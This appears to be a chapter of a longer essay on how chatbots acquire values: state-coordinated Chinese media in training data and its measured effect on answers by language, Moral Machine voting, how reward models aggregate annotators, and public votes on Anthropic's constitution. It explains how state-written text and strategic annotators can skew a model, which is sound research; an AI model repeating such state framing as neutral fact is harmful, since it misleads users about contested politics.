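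Mediafax treats Talkie as proof that different training text can change a model's answers significantly. The text is certainly the most obvious difference between Talkie and the other 24 models, and it probably explains much of the result. But Levine and colleagues also had to turn the model into a conversation partner, and they did so in an unusual way:

1. They made example requests and replies from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and fine-tuned the model on them.
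2. They trained it to follow instructions better, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers.
3. They fine-tuned it again on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Etiquette manuals set out norms, and one that Levine and colleagues used dates from 1859, so some of Talkie's conservatism could come from a few books about proper behaviour rather than from the 260 billion tokens. By contrast, the two steps involving Claude probably moved Talkie towards present-day views. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's feedback made Talkie less true to its period, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after the training.

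The filter also missed some later text. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and it may have picked up some postwar opinions from the same text.

Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same design as Talkie, trained it on web text, and compared the two models on language, numeracy and general knowledge. If someone also gave both models the World Values Survey before any further training, the difference between their answers would come almost entirely from their training text.

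Even then, Talkie would not represent public opinion in 1930. Few farm labourers or housemaids published anything, and only texts that survived in a library could be scanned. According to Mediafax, Talkie's values were still less traditionalist than those prevailing in some Latin American and African countries today. That could be due to who was able to publish in English at the time, or to Claude's influence on the later training.

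### Tracing state media into training data

To isolate the effect of text, researchers need to change the text and keep the later training the same. Waight and colleagues did this in one of six studies on whether government control of the media affects chatbots. They focused on China because they could identify text there that the state had written or selected. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

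They first searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Of its 189 million Chinese-language documents, over 3.1 million, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the state's articles. The share was much higher on political subjects, ranging from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

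Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all such sites would still collect about 2.7 million of the documents. The researchers told Princeton SPIA (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general conversation.

Chinese documents that matched state media text were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times as common as pages from Baidu, which runs China's closest equivalent to Wikipedia. The comparison covers only those two sites, though Zuckerman writes in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* that state media documents were far more common than any other Chinese-language source. More than 98% of the Chinese documents didn't match any of the state's text.

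OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose exactly what they train on, so researchers looked for indirect evidence. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each and checked whether the models produced the rest. Versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. This suggests that their training data included the state's wording.

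The third study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and gave separate copies additional pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date
- a random sample of the remaining Chinese web text

Every copy then received the same standard post-training in English. The researchers asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared their answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a copy's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so.

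When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted state news also answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid.

The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar events in the same period, so the difference between their effects can't come simply from training on more Chinese news. Ordinary Chinese web text is not a neutral baseline, because censors remove some criticism before anyone can collect it. It is also impossible to tell from the text alone how much of the praise in it is sincere.

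### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese text had this effect on commercial models, their answers should depend on the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of answers, translated into the same language, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance.

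ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines "democracy".

To compare more models, the researchers used a language model as the judge. The judge chose the answer to the Chinese question 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. In these two families, at least, the more capable model showed the bigger difference between languages. Real questions from Chinese-speaking users, including 822 from ChatGPT conversations, gave similar results.

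These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report replicating three of the studies, including the comparison of Chinese with English, on the newest models available when the paper came out in 2026.

The last study looked beyond China to 37 countries, including Hungary, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government when asked in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest media, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly more critical.

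This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The judges in this study were also models from the same two companies, though human judges had found the same pattern for China. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study rules out every other explanation. Together, the studies are still persuasive because the third demonstrates a cause and the others find the expected effects in products that people use.

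Language may affect a model's answers on less political subjects too. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 items from the World Values Survey in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model. If the mother speaks two languages, the one she types in could affect the answers she gets more than her choice of chatbot does.

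### Is a large collection safe from manipulation?

The Chinese evidence shows that someone may have shaped the text before any developer collected it. This weakens the argument that collected text is safer than learning from users because a chatbot can't influence what people have already written.

A large collection is also less safe than it looks, because a model answering a question about one subject draws mainly on text about that subject. State-coordinated text made up less than 2% of the Chinese documents but up to 24% of those on the most sensitive topics. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of material on a subject, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. Turkmen-language text about the president of Turkmenistan almost certainly fits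 that description, unlike English-language text about raising teenagers.

The 6,400 articles in the experiment don't indicate how many it would take to influence a commercial chatbot. Llama 2 had little ability in Chinese, and it received the articles in a concentrated dose near the end of training. The same number scattered through a full pretraining collection would presumably have much less effect.

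The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. China has controlled its media for decades for other reasons, and the effect on AI seems to be a by-product. But governments now have a reason to influence chatbots deliberately, as does any company or campaign that can publish on a large scale. People using a chatbot can't see that an answer came from such a source.

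Asking in English doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. ABC News also describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The board asked ten commercial models in English, from the position of a user in Australia, for things like critical pamphlets and limericks about political leaders. The models were much more willing to criticise authorities in countries such as Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The board couldn't determine why. The training data may be responsible, but companies may also have been cautious about legal risk, so this is weaker evidence about web text than the Chinese experiment.

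Developers could hide the difference between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Waight and colleagues point out that this would leave the influence of powerful institutions in place.

### Which stage of training fixes a model's values

Web text matters for a chatbot's values only if its effects survive later training. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's stance, which gives some reason to doubt that those effects survive. They tested Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat moved both models one way and fine-tuning on Alpaca moved both another, despite their different pretraining.

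In later preference training, the choice of algorithm could affect which way the models' views shifted. With the same dataset, two methods made the models more supportive on climate change, while direct preference optimisation left support almost unchanged and raised opposition by 0.10. Engineers generally choose between such methods for technical reasons and may not realise that their choice can also affect a model's political views.

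The Chinese experiment points to a more lasting effect of pretraining. The copies of Llama 2 went through post-training after they were trained on the scripted news, but their Chinese answers still favoured the government. The two results are compatible if post-training mainly changes a model's views on the subjects and in the languages that its examples cover. WildChat and Alpaca both contain material related to immigration. A standard set of English examples contains no Chinese and is unlikely to include much about the Chinese Communist Party. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the models in both were small.

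If it is correct, developers can override the web on the controversies they think of, but pretraining still strongly influences everything else. Developers are likely to write careful example answers about abortion and immigration, but probably not about whether an aunt may post photographs of her niece's baby. Users' ratings can shift a model again after its release, as they did with ChatGPT in April 2025.

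Later training isn't a neutral correction either, because a small group of people designs it. Pourdavood argues in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that written principles may carry the cultural perspective of whoever wrote them. Some developers have asked the public to help write such principles, which gives more people a say, but someone still has to decide whom to ask.

### The case for the human record

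In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats the accumulated human record as an ethical resource for the model. The idea is close to Drexler's case for approval models and has considerable merit.

Web text includes people's reasons for their views, which ratings and votes mostly leave out. For example, a woman describes how it affected her at fifteen to discover that her father had been reading her messages, and a parent describes finding a predator's messages on a daughter's phone just in time. A survey would reduce each account to one answer. A mother deciding whether to read her child's messages can use a model trained on these accounts to learn what harm each choice might do, even if very few people have written about either experience.

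The written record also preserves dissent that an average of opinions would hide. A poll of slave owners and merchants in eighteenth-century Britain would have shown a clear majority in favor of slavery. The published text of the period includes much of that opinion, but also the arguments of abolitionists and the memoirs of people who had been enslaved. A model can take those arguments into account only if its data includes them, and whether it gives them the weight they deserve depends on its later training.

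Models trained on web text seem to learn where people agree. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* cites a study in which models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were confident that drivers should avoid pedestrians and uncertain about assisted suicide.

A government's influence over the record also has limits. Mediafax reports that Chinese models avoid or restrict answers about Taiwan's independence and Tiananmen Square, but that many still give progressive answers on same-sex marriage and gun control. The government's positions don't seem to have displaced the other views these models learned.

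All of this supports using web text to find out which considerations bear on a question. It gives much less support to using it to count how many people hold each view, because prolific writers, filters and governments all distort the count. A language model is a good source if the mother asks what other parents worry about. If she asks what most parents in her country think, a properly sampled survey is better, and a chatbot that can search the web should look for one.

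Developers can also do more to find out who wrote their data. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text in CulturaX by matching long sequences of words. Blocking a list of websites would have missed most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same search on their own collections, in every language they offer. Outsiders can only guess what those collections contain from the phrases a model has memorised.

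## The Moral Machine and how to compute an average view

Web text is a poor guide to how many people hold a view, so researchers sometimes ask people directly. They then need a rule for turning thousands or millions of conflicting answers into one verdict. The Moral Machine, a website that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, collected a huge number of answers, which researchers used in an early attempt to compute decisions.

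### Forty million decisions about a crash

The Moral Machine site opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors judged 13 accidents in a session. In each one, a car's brakes had failed, and the car could either stay on course or swerve. Each choice would kill a different group of up to five characters, who included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenes varied nine things: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save a group.

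People strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With everything else averaged out, they spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They cared much less about whether the car stayed on course. Among the roughly 490,000 visitors who also answered questions about themselves, no difference in age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

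Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also showed a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status less equally.

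Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whether to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not match the population of any country. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Averaging over people therefore gives the country with the most respondents more than 4,000 times the weight of the country with the fewest, while averaging over countries gives them equal weight. Neither average is obviously the right way to find out what humanity thinks.

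### From clicks to a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these choices, by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could decide for the car. They argue that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without settling them, so a machine that has to act needs some approximation that society can accept. Their method has four steps:

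1. Ask each voter to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each voter's choices. The model is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as how many people are involved or whether they are crossing legally.
3. Average the weights over all the voters.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the average weights and pick the highest.

If *w* is a voter's list of weights, and *x* and *z* list the features of two outcomes, the model's probability that the voter picks *x* is

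Φ(*w* · (*x* − *z*))

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching feature and adding the results. Φ is an S-shaped curve very similar to the one in a reward model.

The same method could apply to the question about the teenager's messages. Suppose one voter gives danger to the son a weight of +3 and secrecy a weight of −1, and another gives them +1 and −4. The average weights are +2 and −2.5. If danger and secrecy both measure 1, reading the messages scores −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for leaving them alone. If the danger doubles, reading them scores +1.5. We can therefore use the average weights to score cases that neither voter has seen.

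Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that nearly every familiar voting rule picks the same winner when applied to the averaged model. The proof starts after the third step, when a million different voters have already been averaged into one list of weights. Taking the mean therefore matters more than which voting rule they apply afterward.

Averaging seems to lose little. When the researchers compared the averaged model's choices with a vote among a sample of the individual models, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The individual models are less reliable. Each voter made only about 14 choices, and the models have 23 features. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, even 30 choices per voter produced the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across a million people, which is reasonable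 if the mistakes are random.

They would use the system only when the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. They also question whether features such as sex and profession belong in the system. Awad and colleagues found a fairly weak but clear preference for sparing executives over homeless people, and an averaged model will reproduce it unless somebody removes social status from its list of features.

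A smaller project described by Noothigattu and colleagues looks more promising. It helps 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. Models of these voters predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. Unlike most people who have played the Moral Machine, these voters know the problem and are affected by the result.

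### Sixty against forty

The mean is only one way to combine opinions. Suppose 100 people rate how acceptable it is for a parent to read a fifteen-year-old's messages without asking, from −5 (completely unacceptable) to +5 (completely acceptable). Sixty give it +1 and forty give it −5.

| Rule | How it works | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Counts people for and against | 60 to 40 | Permitted |
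| Median | Takes the middle rating when all are in order | +1 | Permitted |
| Mean | Adds the ratings and divides by the number of people | −1.4 | Forbidden |
| Mean after filtering | First drops ratings more than 4 points from the median | +1 | Permitted |

The majority and the median would give the same verdict if the forty had rated the act −0.1, whereas the mean takes account of how strongly they object. The filter removes all forty objectors and leaves a collection in which everyone agrees, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

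The mean assumes that one person's −5 should count five times as much as another person's +1, though they may use the scale differently. It also rewards exaggeration. If the forty actually feel −1, the mean of honest answers is +0.2, but they can change the result from permission to a ban by writing −5. The sixty can respond by writing +5, which raises the mean to +1. Once everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the mean leads to the same verdict as a majority vote.

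Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a similar pattern when they analysed Noothigattu and colleagues' method. They imagine a population with a majority and a minority, each with its own list of weights. They treat each list as an arrow of the same length, so neither group can gain influence by caring more. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is an arrow between them, closer to the majority's. For a minority of 30%, their model gives these results:

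| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If both groups report their weights strategically, the majority can always choose a report that cancels out the minority's. The majority wins every disputed case whenever the reports settle into a stable state, but they never settle when the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed.

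Visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on pictures and couldn't set their weights directly, so this kind of manipulation would have been harder there, but the shortfall under honest reporting doesn't depend on manipulation.

Feffer and colleagues also looked at other rules. Taking the median of each weight separately removes any individual's reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following that person's views lets a 30% minority win 30% of the disputed cases, and again nobody gains by lying. But two mothers with the same question could then get opposite answers by chance.

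A system that makes many decisions can divide them among groups more deliberately. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model to each country in the Moral Machine data and uses these models as voters over 100 rounds. Under a proportional rule, a group that keeps losing can win some of the later rounds. This works for food donations, where whoever loses out one week can go first the next, but it doesn't help the son, because winning a later decision about someone else won't restore his privacy.

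### A vote that goes in circles

Majority voting has a different problem when there are more than two options. Suppose three relatives advise the mother, who can read the messages secretly, ask her son first, or leave the matter alone.

| Relative | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother, who fears a predator | Read | Ask | Leave |
| Her sister, who values openness | Ask | Leave | Read |
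| Her father, who thinks asking would start a fight | Leave | Read | Ask |

The brother and the father prefer reading to asking. The brother and the sister prefer asking to leaving the matter alone. The sister and the father prefer leaving the matter alone to reading. Each relative has a sensible ranking, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, so every option loses to another by two votes to one.

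Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result, because the option that enters last always wins. If the family first votes between reading and asking, reading wins and then loses to leaving the matter alone. If they start with asking and leaving, asking wins and then loses to reading.

Means and reward models can't produce a circular ranking, because they give each option a number, and numbers have an order. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from these three relatives would score all three options the same, and a developer looking at the scores would see indifference instead of a three-way disagreement.

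### What a reward model counts

The usual way of training a chatbot on human comparisons also combines opinions, though its developers may not think of it as a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a standard reward model trained on a mixed population ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks the options and gives the last one 0 points, the next one up 1 point, and so on. The option with the most points wins, and this is also the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons when every pair of options is compared equally often.

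The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up. The reward model has to combine people's views somehow because its training data records which answer was chosen, but not who chose it or why.

Suppose 100 annotators rank three replies to the mother: a guide to reading the messages, a script for talking to her son, and a refusal to discuss it. Sixty rank the guide first, the script second, and the refusal last. Forty rank the script first, the refusal second, and the guide last.

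| Reply | Points from the sixty | Points from the forty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Script | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Refusal | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The script wins, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer the guide to it. Nobody ranks the refusal first, but if it were removed, the guide would win by 60 to 40. A developer who decides which replies annotators see can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

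Annotators can also change the result. If the sixty dishonestly rank the script last, it falls to 80 points and the guide wins with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid workers have little reason to do this, but users who want to promote a cause might.

The Borda count ignores how much each person gains or loses. In an example from the paper, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. This benefits most students very slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Mentioning the grants has a higher average benefit, but users prefer answers without them in most comparisons.

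Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Comparisons do produce the same ranking as average benefit in some conditions, mainly when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. That may be roughly true of small differences in wording, but it is unlikely to be true of privacy, where one answer can be a minor convenience to most people and a serious harm to a few.

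Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tried it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The standard model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the tests with "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One of the new models, using the bottom of each range as the score, did so in 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. For the mother's question, this cautious rule would count heavily against the guide because some people strongly object to it. It would also let a hostile minority block an answer that everyone else needs.

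### What pooling costs

Comparisons still contain some information about strength of feeling, because people choose less consistently when they care less.

Suppose everyone in the example of the sixty and the forty values the script at 0. Under the usual choice rule, the sixty, who value the guide at +1, choose it 73% of the time, and the forty, who value it at −5, choose it less than 1% of the time. The guide wins only 44% of comparisons, so the script wins, as it would by the mean. But if the sixty valued the guide at +2, they would choose it 88% of the time, and it would win 53% of comparisons even though its mean would still be negative, at −0.8. No one can choose an option more than 100% of the time, so the strongest feelings count for less than they should.

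Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit users can lose from this. They describe RLHF as training a model to please a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit a model could have provided to the average benefit it does provide. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users could get half of the possible average benefit.

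In their model, benefits run from 0 to 1, and a number *k* sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*k* / 2) × (1 + e^−*k*) / (1 − e^−*k*)

when there are many possible answers. With *k* at 5, this is about 2.5. So some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited users.

RLHF can do much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with *k* under the usual limit on how far training can move a model from its starting point. In the example behind the proof, almost everyone likes answer C best and slightly prefers A to B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Most comparisons are between C and either A or B. Because of its few supporters, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit prevents training from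 making C much more likely, the choice is effectively between A and B. RLHF then picks B, the answer nearly everyone likes least, so pooling can sacrifice the majority as well as a minority.

The exponential loss is a worst case that requires the answers annotators compare to differ greatly from those the model tends to give. Developers often have annotators compare the model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the model's usual ones, so their result doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has an exponential loss.

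They also find that a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. For the mother's three relatives, it would recommend each option a third of the time. This reflects the circle in their combined preferences more faithfully than declaring a winner would, though it may not help her much.

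### Three meanings of "extreme"

Every method so far can go wrong if the data includes opinions that shouldn't count, so developers often remove extreme ones. A good definition of "extreme" should exclude an organised troll campaign but not the early abolitionists, a small minority whose view most people now accept.

Suppose fifty trolls join the 100 people rating the mother's question, and all give it +5. The mean rises from −1.4 to +0.7, but the median stays at +1. The filter from the earlier example drops ratings more than 4 points from the median. The trolls' ratings are exactly 4 points away, so the filter keeps all fifty and drops those of the forty sincere objectors. The mean of the remaining ratings is +2.8. Trolls who know the threshold can always stay within it, and if they outnumber everyone else, they can also move the median.

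Sincere people don't adjust their views to fit a threshold, so a filter that removes views far from the average can exclude them. Such a filter would have removed abolitionists from almost any survey of eighteenth-century merchants and landowners, and the more firmly they objected to slavery, the more likely it would have been to remove them. Distance from the average measures how unusual a view is, not whether it is wrong. Meta's filter for unusual corrections from users also risks removing corrections that are right.

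One definition excludes a view only if it is **rejected by every group**, so support from a single group, however small, is enough to keep it. If teenagers count as a group, their objections to having their messages read will survive even if adults outnumber them ten to one. A troll campaign gains little from creating more accounts if every group rejects its view. But someone has to define the groups. If software does this by grouping people who answer alike, fifty trolls who give identical answers become a group of their own, and their view then has the support of one group.

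Whether any group would have supported the early abolitionists depends on which groups were surveyed. A survey of planters, merchants and members of parliament might have found none. Enslaved people would have supported them, but were unlikely to be asked. Some public votes on chatbot principles look for statements that all groups support, a test that abolition would have been even less likely to pass.

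A fixed limit holds however many people vote against it, so it is the strongest defence against trolls. Fifty accounts calling for genocide have no more effect than one. But a fixed limit does nothing about a campaign that stays within it, such as one asking chatbots to help parents read their children's messages.

A German government ethics commission set such a limit for self-driving cars in 2017. Its Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between possible victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out that this conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in their data, to spare the young. They warn that a government taking the German position will have to explain it, especially when a car kills a child to save an adult, but they don't argue that public opinion should decide the rule.

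Whether a limit would have protected the abolitionists depends on which right it protected. A right not to be owned would have excluded the slave owners' view and kept the abolitionists' view. But an eighteenth-century government would more likely have protected property, which legally included enslaved people, and the abolitionists would have violated that limit.

Developers should handle trolls mainly by checking who is sending the ratings. Duplicate accounts, identical wording and a sudden burst of votes are evidence of a campaign. Developers should write down any fixed limits, with reasons, before they look at the data. An unusual opinion isn't evidence of a campaign, so they shouldn't discard moral opinions for being far from the average, though that is a reasonable way to catch typing errors in a survey about shoe sizes.

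### Ethics is not a vote

Many people will object, as Gabriel did, that people can be mistaken, and a machine won't learn what is right from a more accurate count of their opinions. Averaging also leaves out anything people might learn from hearing one another's reasons.

Noothigattu and colleagues partly defend combining many people's moral views by quoting Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that it could produce a better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. The arithmetic supports this when people are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Combining opinions therefore corrects personal quirks but amplifies prejudices that most people share, and we can't tell from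 a survey which is happening.

Awad and colleagues write that public opinion need not be the main arbiter of policy, but that people won't buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' moral rules repugnant. That is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, even if experts write the rules.

The more general reply is that someone has to choose any other rule too. A commission chose Rule 9, Anthropic's staff wrote most of Claude's constitution, and the makers of Delphi-Hybrid picked ten principles from one philosopher.

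This reply is correct, but it doesn't make voting the default. Whoever holds a vote also has to choose who can vote, what the question is and whether strength of feeling counts, and those choices decided the mother's question in the example of the sixty and the forty. The more important issue is whether the people affected can find out what somebody chose and challenge it. Rule 9 is public and short enough for anyone to dispute. The omission of how strongly a teenager objects from a reward model is much harder to challenge, because it is a side effect of the mathematics and nobody had to defend it.

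## Public votes on a chatbot's principles

In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and trained a model on the rules that won the broadest agreement. It ran this project, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that holds public assemblies on AI. OpenAI consulted a similar number of people in 2025. Written principles are easier to challenge than a reward model. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the public can also understand and contribute to them.

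### Who voted

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. A survey company recruited them to match the American population in age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them by race because its tools for tracking participants didn't cover that.

To qualify, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, participants were confused, and one submitted a rambling sentence about a vacation. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This reasoning isn't very convincing, since many people had heard of ChatGPT without reading about AI or discussing it. The filter excluded people who paid little attention to AI, even though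 chatbots affect them too.

Teenagers couldn't vote either, so nobody of the son's age had a say in the rules.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants voted on Polis, a website where people mark each statement "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" and can add statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. That is fewer than 40 votes each, so most people never saw most of the list. The organisers then turned the statements into training principles:

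1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.
2. The team ranked these by a consensus score and worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
3. Three people separately merged statements that overlapped, then settled their differences.
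4. The team reworded each result as an instruction for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The finished constitution has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

The organisers removed three-quarters of the statements in the first step. Many were probably junk, but some were removed because of what a chatbot could do in 2023. The organisers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Some AI agents can now send emails, so the same proposal would raise a real moral question.

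Merging also hid how many people had proposed the same rule. If forty people propose a rule independently, that is some evidence of its importance. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. The company isn't sure it made the right choice, and its own constitution contains repetition, using the word "harmless" six times.

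The rewording in the fourth step turned absolute rules into comparisons. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became an instruction to choose the response "least intended to provide misinformation". If both responses are misleading, the less misleading one satisfies the new version.

The comparison suits the way Constitutional AI works. For each prompt in a database, a grader model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which then serves as the reward model. The grader model therefore determined which answers counted as "respectful", a word the voters had chosen.

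### How the consensus score works

Polis first looks for groups of people who vote alike. It places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and uses a standard clustering method to divide them. In this case it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants. The score for a statement *s* is the product of the agreement rates in all the groups:

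score(*s*) = *P*(agree | group 1) × *P*(agree | group 2) × …

Suppose 100 people fall into a group of 70 and a group of 30, and vote on two statements.

| Statement | Agreement in the group of 70 | Agreement in the group of 30 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| B | 100% | 40% | 82% | 0.40 |

A simple majority vote would rank B slightly above A. The consensus score ranks A well above B because most of the smaller group doesn't support B. Multiplying the rates gives both groups the same influence, whatever their size.

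Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, because stopping at 95 ideas set the cut-off score at 0.723, above the average of 0.64. With two groups, a statement could reach the cut-off with about 85% agreement in each, or with unanimous support in one and 72.3% in the other. If the software had found three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90% in each. A "Pass" lowers the agreement rate as much as a "Disagree" does, so people who were unsure could keep a statement out.

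*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. In the example, nine people in the smaller group can block a statement that everyone else supports, because agreement in their group falls to 70%. Blocking it from the larger group would take twenty people, since with ten objectors the score is still 0.86. A minority has much more protection if the software identifies it as a group, but Polis groups people by how they vote on the whole list. If disabled people agree with their neighbours about nearly everything except the rule that matters most to them, they would be scattered across both groups and could lose on that rule.

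The score also lets a group block a rule but not get one adopted on its own. A protection that the smaller group badly wants fails if the larger group finds it unnecessary.

### What happens to contested statements

The team left out two contradictory statements that each lacked support across the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare.

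The same could easily happen with the mother's question. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree that a chatbot should help parents monitor their children's phones. That rule scores 0.27. The opposite rule, that it should never help, gets 20% and 80%, for a score of 0.16. The constitution would then contain neither rule.

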